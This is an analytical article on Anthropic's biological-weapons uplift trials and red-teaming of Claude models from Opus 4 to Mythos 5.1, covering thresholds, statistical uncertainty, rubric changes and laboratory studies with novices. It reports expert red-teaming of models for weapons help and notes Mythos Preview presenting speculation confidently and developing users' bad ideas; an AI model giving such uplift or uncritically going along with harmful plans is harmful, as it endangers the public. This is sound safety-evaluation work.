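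Opus 4's most reassuring result came from 33 knowledge questions written by Deloitte staff. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic collected answers to them from three groups: novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the field, and experts with doctorates in it. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the most recent Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference seems unlikely to reflect a real gap in knowledge, since Opus 4 was better than both models at almost everything else. Anthropic put little trust in the scores because graders had marked the models' answers by hand. It had reported a score of 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and then 18 in May, though the model hadn't changed.

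The virology questions with images could no longer help rule anything out, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts' average. Another SecureBio test checked whether a model could complete a full design task while avoiding suppliers' safety checks. Every model completed only part of the task.

### How the evidence became a precaution

These results left unclear whether Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. The uplift was large but under the 2.8× threshold, and only one of the two virology scores was over its threshold. The experts saw more risk in some areas and continued failure in others. Anthropic said it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for Opus 4, which was enough under its policy to require ASL-3 safeguards.

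Anthropic had chosen the ASL-3 safeguards before it had the trial results. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic says it wanted the protections to be working before they became necessary and expected to need practice running them.

Anthropic had already planned the safeguards that Opus 4 launched with, so a much lower score in the trial would probably not have changed them, and a much higher one would only have justified them more firmly. The tests had more influence on the decision to put Sonnet 4, which was released the same day, under ASL-2, and on whether Anthropic described ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution or a necessity.

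Anthropic is not entirely consistent about whether its policy required the stronger safeguards. Its announcement cites the rule that requires them in cases of doubt, but also says the policy "allows" the decision, because Anthropic may apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. The plan to use the safeguards was voluntary when Anthropic made it early in 2025, but Anthropic's own rules made them compulsory once the tests had failed to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

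Three weeks after the release, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI examined the decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). They quote Anthropic as calling ASL-3 a "precautionary and provisional action" and citing continued improvements in the model's knowledge of such weapons. This argument relies on a trend, and a model can be much better than the last one and still be below the threshold. Anthropic was careful not to claim that the model had crossed it.

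The policy also required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level up, ASL-4, which concerns help to state programmes. Anthropic was much more confident about this, although the human evidence was thinner. A single expert in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model for two days and found that it gave some uplift in at least one place, but was about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 was clearly below the lower threshold on four of six automated computational biology tests. Anthropic also used a set of creative biology questions, but warned that they were only a weak signal and that it was unclear what a passing score would be.

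Although the threshold is named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the new classifiers at first blocked only content about biological weapons. The appendix to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a further uplift trial, with 24 novices in three groups, in which people using a safeguarded model did no better than people with only the internet.

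Anthropic also disclosed, more than a year later, a large gap in the classifiers' coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

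### Did Anthropic ever settle the question?

In May 2025, Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if the model was below the threshold. It warned that determining this takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. It has not announced whether Opus 4 is above or below it.

In September 2025, Anthropic was still calling the decision precautionary. By February 2026 it had released several more capable models, and its first Risk Report used the Opus 4 trial as part of the evidence about all of them. In that report, Anthropic wrote that it had "significant uncertainty" about the level of risk that Opus 4 and its successors posed. It did not know enough about who the attackers would be or how skilled they would be, and experts disagreed about how much practical know-how matters.

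By then Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for any model whose general capabilities, judged from automated tests, were similar to or greater than Opus 4's. It could therefore protect later models without knowing whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible precaution, but it also removed most of the practical reason to find out.

In 2025, Anthropic presented 2.8× as the most uplift that would keep risk acceptable, with significant additional risk starting at 5×. By that definition, Opus 4 was at the upper end of the acceptable range and about halfway to the level of significant additional risk. The later Risk Report calls 2.8× the "ASL-3 threshold", so a reader who sees only its table would conclude that Opus 4 narrowly missed the danger level.

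Anthropic dropped the CBRN-3 threshold when it rewrote its policy that month. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says that after two and a half years under the old policy, the company still found it difficult to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the company's announcement, models now had enough biological knowledge to pass the readily available tests, but there was not enough evidence to make a strong public case that the risk was high. The announcement called this situation, which Opus 4 had been in from the start, a "zone of ambiguity".

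In its second Risk Report, from August 2026, Anthropic said that it was now acting as though its models could significantly assist people seeking chemical or biological weapons, Webull reported. That statement is about Anthropic's 2026 models, which are far more capable than Opus 4, and "acting as though" again describes a precaution.

The following month, Anthropic said that Opus 4 and another model from 2025 had been "well below" the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. But a model can be of little use to an expert and still greatly help a beginner, and the 2025 trial was about beginners. The CBRN-3 threshold concerned people with basic technical training, and in the same passage, which WDBO quotes, Anthropic explains that the safeguards on those older models were mostly meant to keep novices from getting help.

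## How much can such a trial show?

The Claude Opus 4 trial is good evidence that the model helped people write better plans. It is weaker evidence of how much the model helped, because each group had only 8 to 10 people. It also cannot show whether a better plan would have worked in a laboratory. Researchers have since tested beginners doing laboratory work, including 153 in the summer of 2025, and found much less benefit than in written tasks.

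### The margin of error on 2.53×

Anthropic reported average scores of 25% ± 13% for the internet group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group but did not explain the "±". It might be the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically fall from the average, or the standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary if Anthropic repeated the trial with different people. It might also be a 95% margin of error, which is about twice the standard error.

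Suppose it is the standard deviation and each group had nine people. The standard error is then 13 divided by the square root of nine, or 4.33 points. To find the uncertainty in the ratio, divide each group's standard error by its average and combine the two fractions:

√[(4.33 ÷ 25)² + (4.33 ÷ 63)²] = 0.186

This is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. Statisticians use logarithms here because doubling and halving are equally large effects, but 2 is further from 1 than 0.5 is. Multiplying 0.186 by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.365 on the logarithmic scale, and converting back gives a factor of e^0.365, or 1.44. The interval runs from 2.53 ÷ 1.44 to 2.53 × 1.44, or about 1.8 to 3.6.

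The same method gives the other rows below. For Claude Sonnet 4, the calculation uses its score of 42% ± 11%.

| Meaning of "±" | Standard error, internet group | 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift | 95% interval for Sonnet 4's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.3 points | 1.8× to 3.6× | 1.2× to 2.5× |
| 95% margin of error | 6.6 points | 1.4× to 4.4× | 0.9× to 3.0× |
| Standard error | 13 points | 0.8× to 7.6× | 0.5× to 5.3× |

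These intervals are approximate, and a stricter calculation for such small groups would widen them slightly. All three intervals for Opus 4 contain 2.8×, the highest uplift at which Anthropic thought the risk would still be acceptable.

The last row is very unlikely to be right. A standard error of 13 points in a group of nine implies a standard deviation of 39 points. With an average of 25% on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation would be only about 45 points even if every participant had scored either 0 or 100. To reach 39, the internet group would have had to produce a couple of nearly perfect plans, with the rest nearly worthless.

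On either of the other readings, the model clearly helped. The gap between the groups was 38 points, give or take about 12 points on the first reading and 18 on the second. Anthropic was right to say that it could not rule out a true uplift above 2.8×. If the interval is treated as a probability curve for the true ratio, the chance that it was above 2.8× is about 30% on the first reading and 36% on the second. With the same averages and spread, the trial would have needed about 120 people in each group to distinguish 2.53× from 2.8× on the first reading, and more than 270 on the second.

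The conclusion for Sonnet 4 depends on what "±" means. Anthropic wrote that its results suggested the model did not meet the ASL-3 bar. If "±" is a standard deviation, the interval stops at 2.5× and supports that conclusion. If it is a 95% margin, the interval includes both 2.8× and no benefit, so the trial alone would have settled very little about Sonnet 4.

None of these intervals accounts for poorly matched groups. Anthropic called the trial controlled but did not mention assigning participants at random. If assignment was not random, the Opus 4 group may have included better planners to begin with.

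Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights used a stricter statistical rule in a study described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They counted uplift as "material" only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Setting the rule in advance is an improvement on an unexplained "±". But a small trial rarely produces a statistically significant result, so under this rule a developer could clear a dangerous model by testing it on too few people. Anthropic's policy placed the burden of proof the other way, which is safer when groups are this small.

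### Why a ratio is an awkward yardstick

About 86% of the variance in the 2.53× estimate calculated above comes from the internet group, which did not use Claude. An error of four points is a much larger fraction of that group's 25% average than of the Opus 4 group's 63%. If the internet group's true average was 22%, the uplift was 2.9×, and if it was 28%, the uplift was 2.25×. Anthropic would have reduced the uncertainty more by adding people to the internet group than by adding them to the Opus 4 group.

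Scores stop at 100%, so the control group's average also limits how high the ratio can go. The highest possible ratio was 4× in the Opus 4 trial, and 4.2× and 3.7× in the two Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials. None of these trials could have reached the 5× threshold, which requires a control group average of 20% or less.

The alternative threshold, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", is hard to reconcile with the 5× threshold. A gain of 80 percentage points equals 5× only for a rise from 20% to 100%. If the threshold instead refers to the 80% average that Anthropic had pre-registered, it equals an uplift of only 3.2× when the control group averages 25%. A model could then be classified as creating significant additional risk under one version and fall in the unclassified middle range under the other.

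A ratio also changes with the difficulty of the rubric, even if the model's help stays the same. Suppose graders add 25 easy points to a 100-point rubric and everyone earns them. The internet group goes from 25 out of 100 to 50 out of 125, or 40%. The Opus 4 group goes from 63 out of 100 to 88 out of 125, or about 70%. The gap in raw points is still 38, but the uplift falls from 2.5× to less than 1.8×.

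### What happened when the rubric changed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift fell from about 2.1× to 1.53× under Deloitte's updated rubric, apparently after the earlier plans were marked again. The new rubric roughly halved the model's advantage over the internet, from about 110% to 53%.

Anthropic published only the new ratio, without the two groups' new scores or an account of what Deloitte had changed. The revised rubric may well be better, but it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift by almost 0.6, and Opus 4 was only 0.27 below the 2.8× threshold. Anthropic had adopted that threshold under the old rubric and kept it under the new one. If the old rubric raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the result would be about 3.5×, well above the threshold. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, but what an uplift of 2.8× meant clearly depended on the rubric.

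Comparisons that use a single rubric are more reliable. The participants differed, but Opus 4's lead over the two Sonnet models is large and matches what the red-teamers saw.

Grading also varied on the 33 knowledge questions, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 17 to 18 between system cards. This made no difference because the threshold was 27. The uplift trial had much less room for such variation, and Anthropic didn't report how closely Deloitte's graders agreed.

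### A better score is not a working plan

A rubric adds up points, but a real project fails if any essential step fails, so it is very hard to convert a score into a chance of success. If a project had five independent steps, and a group's score were its chance of getting each step right, the internet group would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts (0.25^5) and the Opus 4 group about once in ten (0.63^5). A 2.5× uplift in score would then mean a hundredfold increase in success. If the project also had a sixth step that nobody in either group could do, both groups would always fail and there would be no uplift in success.

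Both versions are unrealistic, but the same trial result is compatible with either. Anthropic did not publish its probabilistic model of real-world uplift with the results.

The count of critical failures is a more relevant measure. Every participant's plan contained at least one, so graders thought none of the plans would work. But a group of nine people is too small to rule out occasional success. If 28% of people with Opus 4 could write a workable plan, a group of nine would still produce none about one time in 20. A success rate far below 28% would matter for an event as serious as a pandemic.

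Amazon tried to measure success more directly. Specialists who did not know which group had written a plan scored each stage for accuracy and completeness and estimated its probability of success. The study separated help with writing a plan from scratch, which Anthropic also measured, from help with improving an existing plan. Gupta and colleagues found that the assisted plans sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions but confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, so good advice did not always produce a measurably better plan. The probabilities were still the graders' opinions, since nobody could carry out the plans to check them.

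### Testing beginners at the bench

Ho and Berg asked whether the industry's tests are strong evidence about what amateurs could do. The obvious way to find out is to put amateurs in a laboratory with harmless materials. Anthropic had tried this in its small 2024 pilot, but the procedures were so easy that Claude had little room to help.

A trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is run for the US government, had a similar problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common but complex procedure. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. One person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, three and four had finished. If the model made no difference,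 the AI group would still lead by at least as much on the first attempt about one time in four by chance. Specialists also helped people who were stuck, which makes the groups' results harder to compare.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that an experiment cannot detect real uplift if most of the control group can complete the task. They also noticed that a model can fail in the lab in ways a written test would miss. An earlier version of ChatGPT that they tried, which could see and speak, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

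The much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4 and ran without safety classifiers.

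Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks modelled part of the work of producing a virus, but they used harmless materials and did not connect into a single process. The organisers provided goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training. They blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from, and Active Site had registered its main measure of success in advance.

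Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation of major AI developers, funded the study. Anthropic co-sponsored it through the Forum. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

| Result | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
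| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result showed no benefit from AI, but other results were more favourable. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and finished cell culture (keeping living cells growing outside the body) about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The difference in cell culture success narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059), but reached it among those who attended regularly. The researchers chose the model behind the pooled estimate after seeing the data, so that estimate deserves less weight than the main result.

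The core tasks were so hard that only nine people finished them. Active Site had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Tasks that almost nobody can finish make uplift hard to detect, as did the opposite problem in the two small pilots.

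The trial is still relevant to Anthropic's threshold of 2.8× uplift, which Anthropic meant for real-world conditions. A laboratory is closer to those conditions than a written plan is. Both upper limits in the table are 2.62×, just under the threshold, and the central estimates are far lower. An uplift of 2.8× on such tasks looks unlikely for beginners of this kind using mid-2025 models.

Uplift over a whole project could be larger. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, the combined effect would be 1.42³, or about 2.9×. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, since the same statistical model gave only 1.32× for the three core tasks together. But the interval for that estimate ran from 0.69× to 2.35×, and a weapons project has many more than three steps.

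### Beginners on computer tasks

The results look very different when beginners work only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and most did only one task, either with or without AI.

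Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the description. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Odds ratios exaggerate the difference when readers take them for ordinary ratios. The same conversion would turn Opus 4's 2.53× into 5.1×, above the 5× threshold, although rubric scores are not really chances and should not be read that way.

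Even 3.4× is a large effect. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. But the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

On most of the problem sets, the best AI model scored higher alone than the beginners did with AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, for example, the models scored 49% and the assisted beginners 25%. The beginners were overruling good answers or failing to get them from the models. So a trial with human participants can make a model look weaker than it is, and the gap may close as people get better at using AI.

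The second surprise was that AI made no difference on a long virology exercise, where the internet group averaged 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because the organisers had given everybody the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. This is plausible, but the organisers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help. If Zhang and colleagues are right, models help beginners partly by finding the right source, and a trial would show less uplift if its control group had better sources.

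### Is hands-on skill really the barrier?

Most of the disagreement about written trials is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing lab work. If it is the main obstacle, a model that improves plans may leave an attacker no closer to a weapon. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought that others overstated it as a barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a later analysis raised the same objection to the Active Site trial, arguing that such studies understate the risk.

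In the Active Site trial, cell culture was supposed to be a good test of tacit knowledge, because beginners normally learn it from a mentor and have to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group succeeded at it without a teacher or AI. This result supports Anthropic's suspicion, formed after its 2024 pilot, that tacit knowledge is less of a bottleneck than many people think.

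On the other hand, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video can show movements that are hard to convey in text. People in the AI group also lost some confidence in the models between weeks two and eight, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

But lack of manual skill was not the only reason the beginners failed. On one of the core tasks they had to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right materials, and the models often got both wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. Better models could fix these errors of information even if the beginners' manual skill did not improve.

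Beginners succeeded without help in Anthropic's pilot, which is a reason to worry more about biological attacks in general but not evidence that Claude makes them easier. If hands-on skill is less of a barrier than experts assumed, attackers are more dangerous with or without AI, and a good plan would help them more. However, the model can add less to the lab work, because beginners could already do it.

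### Do written trials overstate the risk?

Written trials may overstate how much a model would help an attacker, because a written plan leaves out much of what an attack requires. Anthropic lists tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence among the missing factors. The Active Site trial also left out much of this, since participants worked in a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain equipment or link the tasks together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites these material barriers, along with the difficulty of running uplift studies, as reasons for substantial uncertainty about what AI's biological knowledge means in practice. The estimates also fit this view, since Opus 4 improved written plans by 2.53×, while a group of models that included it improved a typical laboratory task by perhaps 1.4×. The two figures measure different things, and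 their intervals overlap, but nothing in the laboratory results suggests that the written trial missed a large benefit.

There are also good reasons to think a written trial understates the risk. Two days is short compared with the months a determined attacker might spend. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the AI group's scores rose over time on most of the problem sets, while the internet group's hardly changed, so a longer trial might have found more uplift. Contractors may also score lower because they are less motivated than an attacker. Any AI use in the control group, which McCaslin and colleagues warn about, would shrink the measured difference. Anthropic's participants had only Claude, whereas an attacker could check one company's model against another's.

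The laboratory trial also probably understates what a skilled user could do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the study, wrote for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect, but thought the result pointed to a lower risk than most experts had inferred from the models' scores on automated tests. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards.

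The evidence suggests that written trials overstate how much the models of mid-2025 help beginners. This may not be true for experts, because none of these laboratory studies tested them. The studies also cannot show how a person's written results relate to their laboratory results, because none asked the same person to write a plan and then carry out a harmless version of it.

A trial's result also applies only to the models its participants used. According to Righetti, four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late for either to make much difference. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while a developer may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposed running large trials separately from releases,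 perhaps twice a year, and using them to check whether the faster tests still predict what people can do.

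## How did the trials change for models after Claude Opus 4?

After Claude Opus 4, Anthropic moved from testing whether Claude could help beginners make a known weapon to testing whether it could help trained biologists, or a well-funded team, develop a new one. It recruited people with doctorates, set them harder tasks, and came to rely more on experts' opinions than on scores. Each time, Anthropic concluded that the model was below the higher threshold, though it found this harder to judge. In April 2026, it also judged a model by a much stricter mark than the one it had pre-registered five months earlier. The model would have passed the earlier mark.

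### Why the question changed

By February 2026 Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for any model about as capable as Opus 4, so another trial with beginners would have changed little. Anthropic still had to decide whether a model needed stronger safeguards. Under its old policy, that depended on the CBRN-4 threshold, which Anthropic described in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 as the ability to raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy, the decision has depended on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

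A beginner cannot stand in for a scientist in a state programme, so the participants had to change. Their work also became harder to grade. Graders can check a plan for a known weapon against a rubric because somebody has already worked out the steps, but they can only give an opinion on whether a novel weapon would work. Anthropic kept a rubric for one trial by choosing a difficult task with a published solution. It asked experts to rate novel ideas.

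It also admitted it had a limited understanding of state programmes and the abilities that mattered to them, partly because much of the information is restricted.

### The Claude Opus 4.5 trial

For Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists had to write a complete laboratory protocol for a demanding virology task. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, which listed 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic pre-registered two results, either of which would be an important signal of increasing capability: an uplift of more than 2× in average score, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures among people with the model.

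Opus 4.5 came close to the first mark but was further from the second. The control averages and gaps in the table are calculated from the scores and ratios that Anthropic published.

| Model | Average score with the model | Uplift | Implied control average | Gap | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3% | 1.32× | 31% | 10 points | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82× | 27% | 22 points | 8.36 |
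| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97× | 34% | 33 points | 5.8 |

The 1.82× for Opus 4 is not a correction of the 2.53× behind the May 2025 decision. It comes from a different task.

The control group scored about 34%, so the Opus 4.5 group needed an average just under 68% to reach 2×. It missed by about one point. The group had ten people, so it would have reached 2× if one of them had scored 10 points higher. Anthropic was right to describe the result as below its threshold, but such a small margin is almost no evidence of whether the true uplift was above or below 2×.

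The comparison with Opus 4 is also difficult because both groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, rather than the two days given to both groups in the Opus 4 trial. The extra time may explain why the later control group did better. Anthropic therefore compared each model with the control group from the same trial, which was the right choice. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the earlier control average would have given about 2.4× and attributed the benefit of the two extra days to the model.

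Critical failures can't be adjusted this way, because Anthropic counted them only in the assisted group. The longer trial could explain some of the fall from 8.36 to 5.8. However, Anthropic later explained that the Opus 4.5 participants had 16 working hours within their four days. If the Opus 4 participants worked two eight-hour days, they had the same number of hours, and the difference in trial length matters less than it seems.

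A single expert in bioengineering and biosecurity also questioned Opus 4.5 for two days and, for the first time with a Claude model, judged some of its creative ideas for enhanced threats credible. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also red-teamed the model during a one-week window. Anthropic described what the centre had looked for but gave no findings.

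On the automated tests, Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% and 91.2% on the two long virology tasks, both above the 80% rule-in mark for ASL-3. It remained below the rule-out mark on three of six computational biology tasks. It scored 52.4% on SecureBio's creative biology questions, slightly higher than its predecessors and far above the 14% that biologists with doctorates scored on a subset. Anthropic warned that such tests can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which small improvements hide the crossing of an important threshold.

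Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, but conceded that the case was less clear than it would have liked. It expected that clearly ruling this out might soon be difficult or impossible.

### A stricter mark for Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran the virology trial again for Claude Opus 4.6 and for Claude Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model. The participants again had doctorates, and none had expertise in biological weapons or defence. Anthropic reported the following averages in the Mythos Preview system card.

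| Group | Size | Time allowed | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 16 hours over 4 days | 5.6 |
| With Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 16 hours over 3 days | 6.6 |
| With Mythos Preview | 12 people | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

An average of 4.3 would have counted as an important signal for Opus 4.5, when the threshold was anything below 4.5. But Anthropic now called a result notable only if the average was below 1.8. It justified the new threshold by pointing out that the task had a known, published solution. It didn't mention the earlier threshold in this discussion, or say whether it had chosen the new one before seeing the results.

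The trial's purpose had also changed. In November, Anthropic used it as evidence about ASL-4, the level above the safeguards it already had in place. In April, Anthropic listed it as a test for known biological weapons, which fall under the lower CB-1 threshold. A notable result for the lower threshold therefore required better performance than one for the higher threshold had previously. Anthropic also dropped the 2× mark.

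There is a reasonable case for the stricter number. Any one of the 18 failures would ruin the procedure, so nearly all protocols in a group averaging 4.5 failures would fail. If each failure were equally likely and independent, a protocol in that group would have a 0.75^18 chance of avoiding all 18, or about 1 in 180. At an average of 1.8, the chance would be 0.9^18, or about 1 in 7. Real errors cluster because a careful participant avoids many of them at once, so flawless protocols would probably be more common than this in both cases. The calculation still shows why Anthropic called its first mark highly conservative. Anthropic had warned in November that it might change the marks.

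It also shows that the new mark is not at all cautious. An early warning should come before a group averages 1.8 failures, because by then a fair number of its members may be writing protocols with no fatal error. Anthropic could have reported that Mythos Preview had passed the old mark and explained why it no longer thought that mark important. Someone who read only the April system card would not know that the model had passed an earlier mark.

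It is unclear whether the rubric stayed the same. Both versions had 18 critical failures, and Anthropic presented the results side by side, which suggests that it considered them comparable. But it gave the Opus 4.5 average as 5.8 in November and 5.6 in April, which for ten people is a change from 58 total failures to 56. A few corrected grades or a small revision of the rubric would explain the difference. Mythos Preview was only 0.2 below the old mark, so even a change that small matters.

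The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the group using the older Opus 4.5, but it had one day fewer, and results can vary a lot between groups of ten. The difference between the Mythos Preview group and the internet-only control group was clearer. Anthropic described it as significant, although the control group had only six people. No participant wrote a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same number as the best written with Opus 4.6.

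The last row of the table may be the most important. Working alone with extra software tools, Mythos Preview made slightly fewer critical failures than the biologists who used it, and all five of its protocols scored at or above the middle of the human group. The biologists' doctorates evidently added little to the written protocols. The result is also relevant to beginners, since someone with much less training could ask for the same document. They would still have to carry it out, and Anthropic stressed that the work is difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol.

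### What the experts' grades measured

For novel weapons, Anthropic relied mainly on expert red-teaming. The Opus 4.5 test had used one expert, whom Anthropic replaced with a panel of more than a dozen biology experts. It also added two chemical weapons experts, having run no specific tests of its own on chemical weapons in November. The experts followed a structured exercise covering every stage of a project. The biological scenarios had to be significantly worse than COVID-19, and the chemical ones worse than the deadliest known terrorist attacks.

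The experts graded uplift from 0 to 4, where 1 meant help comparable to a junior specialist's and 3 meant help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. They also graded the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. Anthropic focused more on uplift because experts can devise feasible plans without a model.

Mythos Preview's median uplift grade was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. It therefore exactly met the mark for CB-1 and was far below the mark for CB-2. The CB-2 mark required at least three grades of 4, and there were only two chemistry experts, so exceptional ability in chemistry alone would not have met it.

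The CB-1 mark is an odd fit for its threshold, because CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training but the grade of 2 describes time saved for an expert. Anthropic reasoned that a model must be able to combine published knowledge and give the guidance a typical expert could give before it can help a beginner significantly. That ability is not sufficient, however, because a beginner may follow advice that an expert would recognise as wrong.

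The experts found plenty of such advice. Mythos Preview tended to recommend complicated approaches over simple ones, and it presented speculation as confidently as established steps. When a user proposed a bad idea, it usually developed the idea instead of objecting. Anthropic's case that the model was below CB-2 depended largely on these faults of judgement.

Anthropic checked the experts' view with what it called a catastrophic-scenario uplift trial. Ten biologists with doctorates, again without weapons or defence expertise, had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to produce a detailed plan. Several outside experts graded each plan. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the model had substantially improved even one credibly executable plan and the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard, and even the best contained technical gaps.

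Requiring only one good plan makes sense, since an attacker needs only one. The extra condition makes less sense because, if each model is slightly better than the last, its results may never stand out from the previous generation's. Anthropic had described this frog-boiling problem in November.

Anthropic contrasted these failures with the red-teaming, in which experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, and concluded that Mythos Preview multiplied the abilities people already had. The contrast shows that expertise still mattered. But Anthropic described no control group of biologists working without the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model added to the experts' abilities, and the graders had to estimate it.

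Anthropic found it hard to say confidently whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1, and protected the model as though it had. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 and that the risk of catastrophe from known weapons was very low but not negligible.

### A closer call on Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 followed in mid-2026. Anthropic again treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and decided that it did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

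That admission would have been awkward under the April definition of CB-2, which was based on whether a model could significantly help such actors. The May revision requires that a model be able to replace a scarce specialist. A model can greatly speed up a team without being able to replace a specialist, so both of Anthropic's statements can be true. But the decision on Mythos 5 depended heavily on the new wording.

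Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained below the CB-2 threshold because it was poor at open-ended ideas and design and had poor strategic judgement. Anthropic still restricted access to the model's abilities in dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve both medicine and weapons, more tightly than it did for less capable models. As with Opus 4 a year earlier, it strengthened the safeguards without declaring that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had also reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and did not apply the expanded restrictions to it.

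### Specialists and generalists with Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, listed uplift trials among its methods but gave no result from a trial with a control group. Its evidence from human participants came from red-teaming and a new team exercise.

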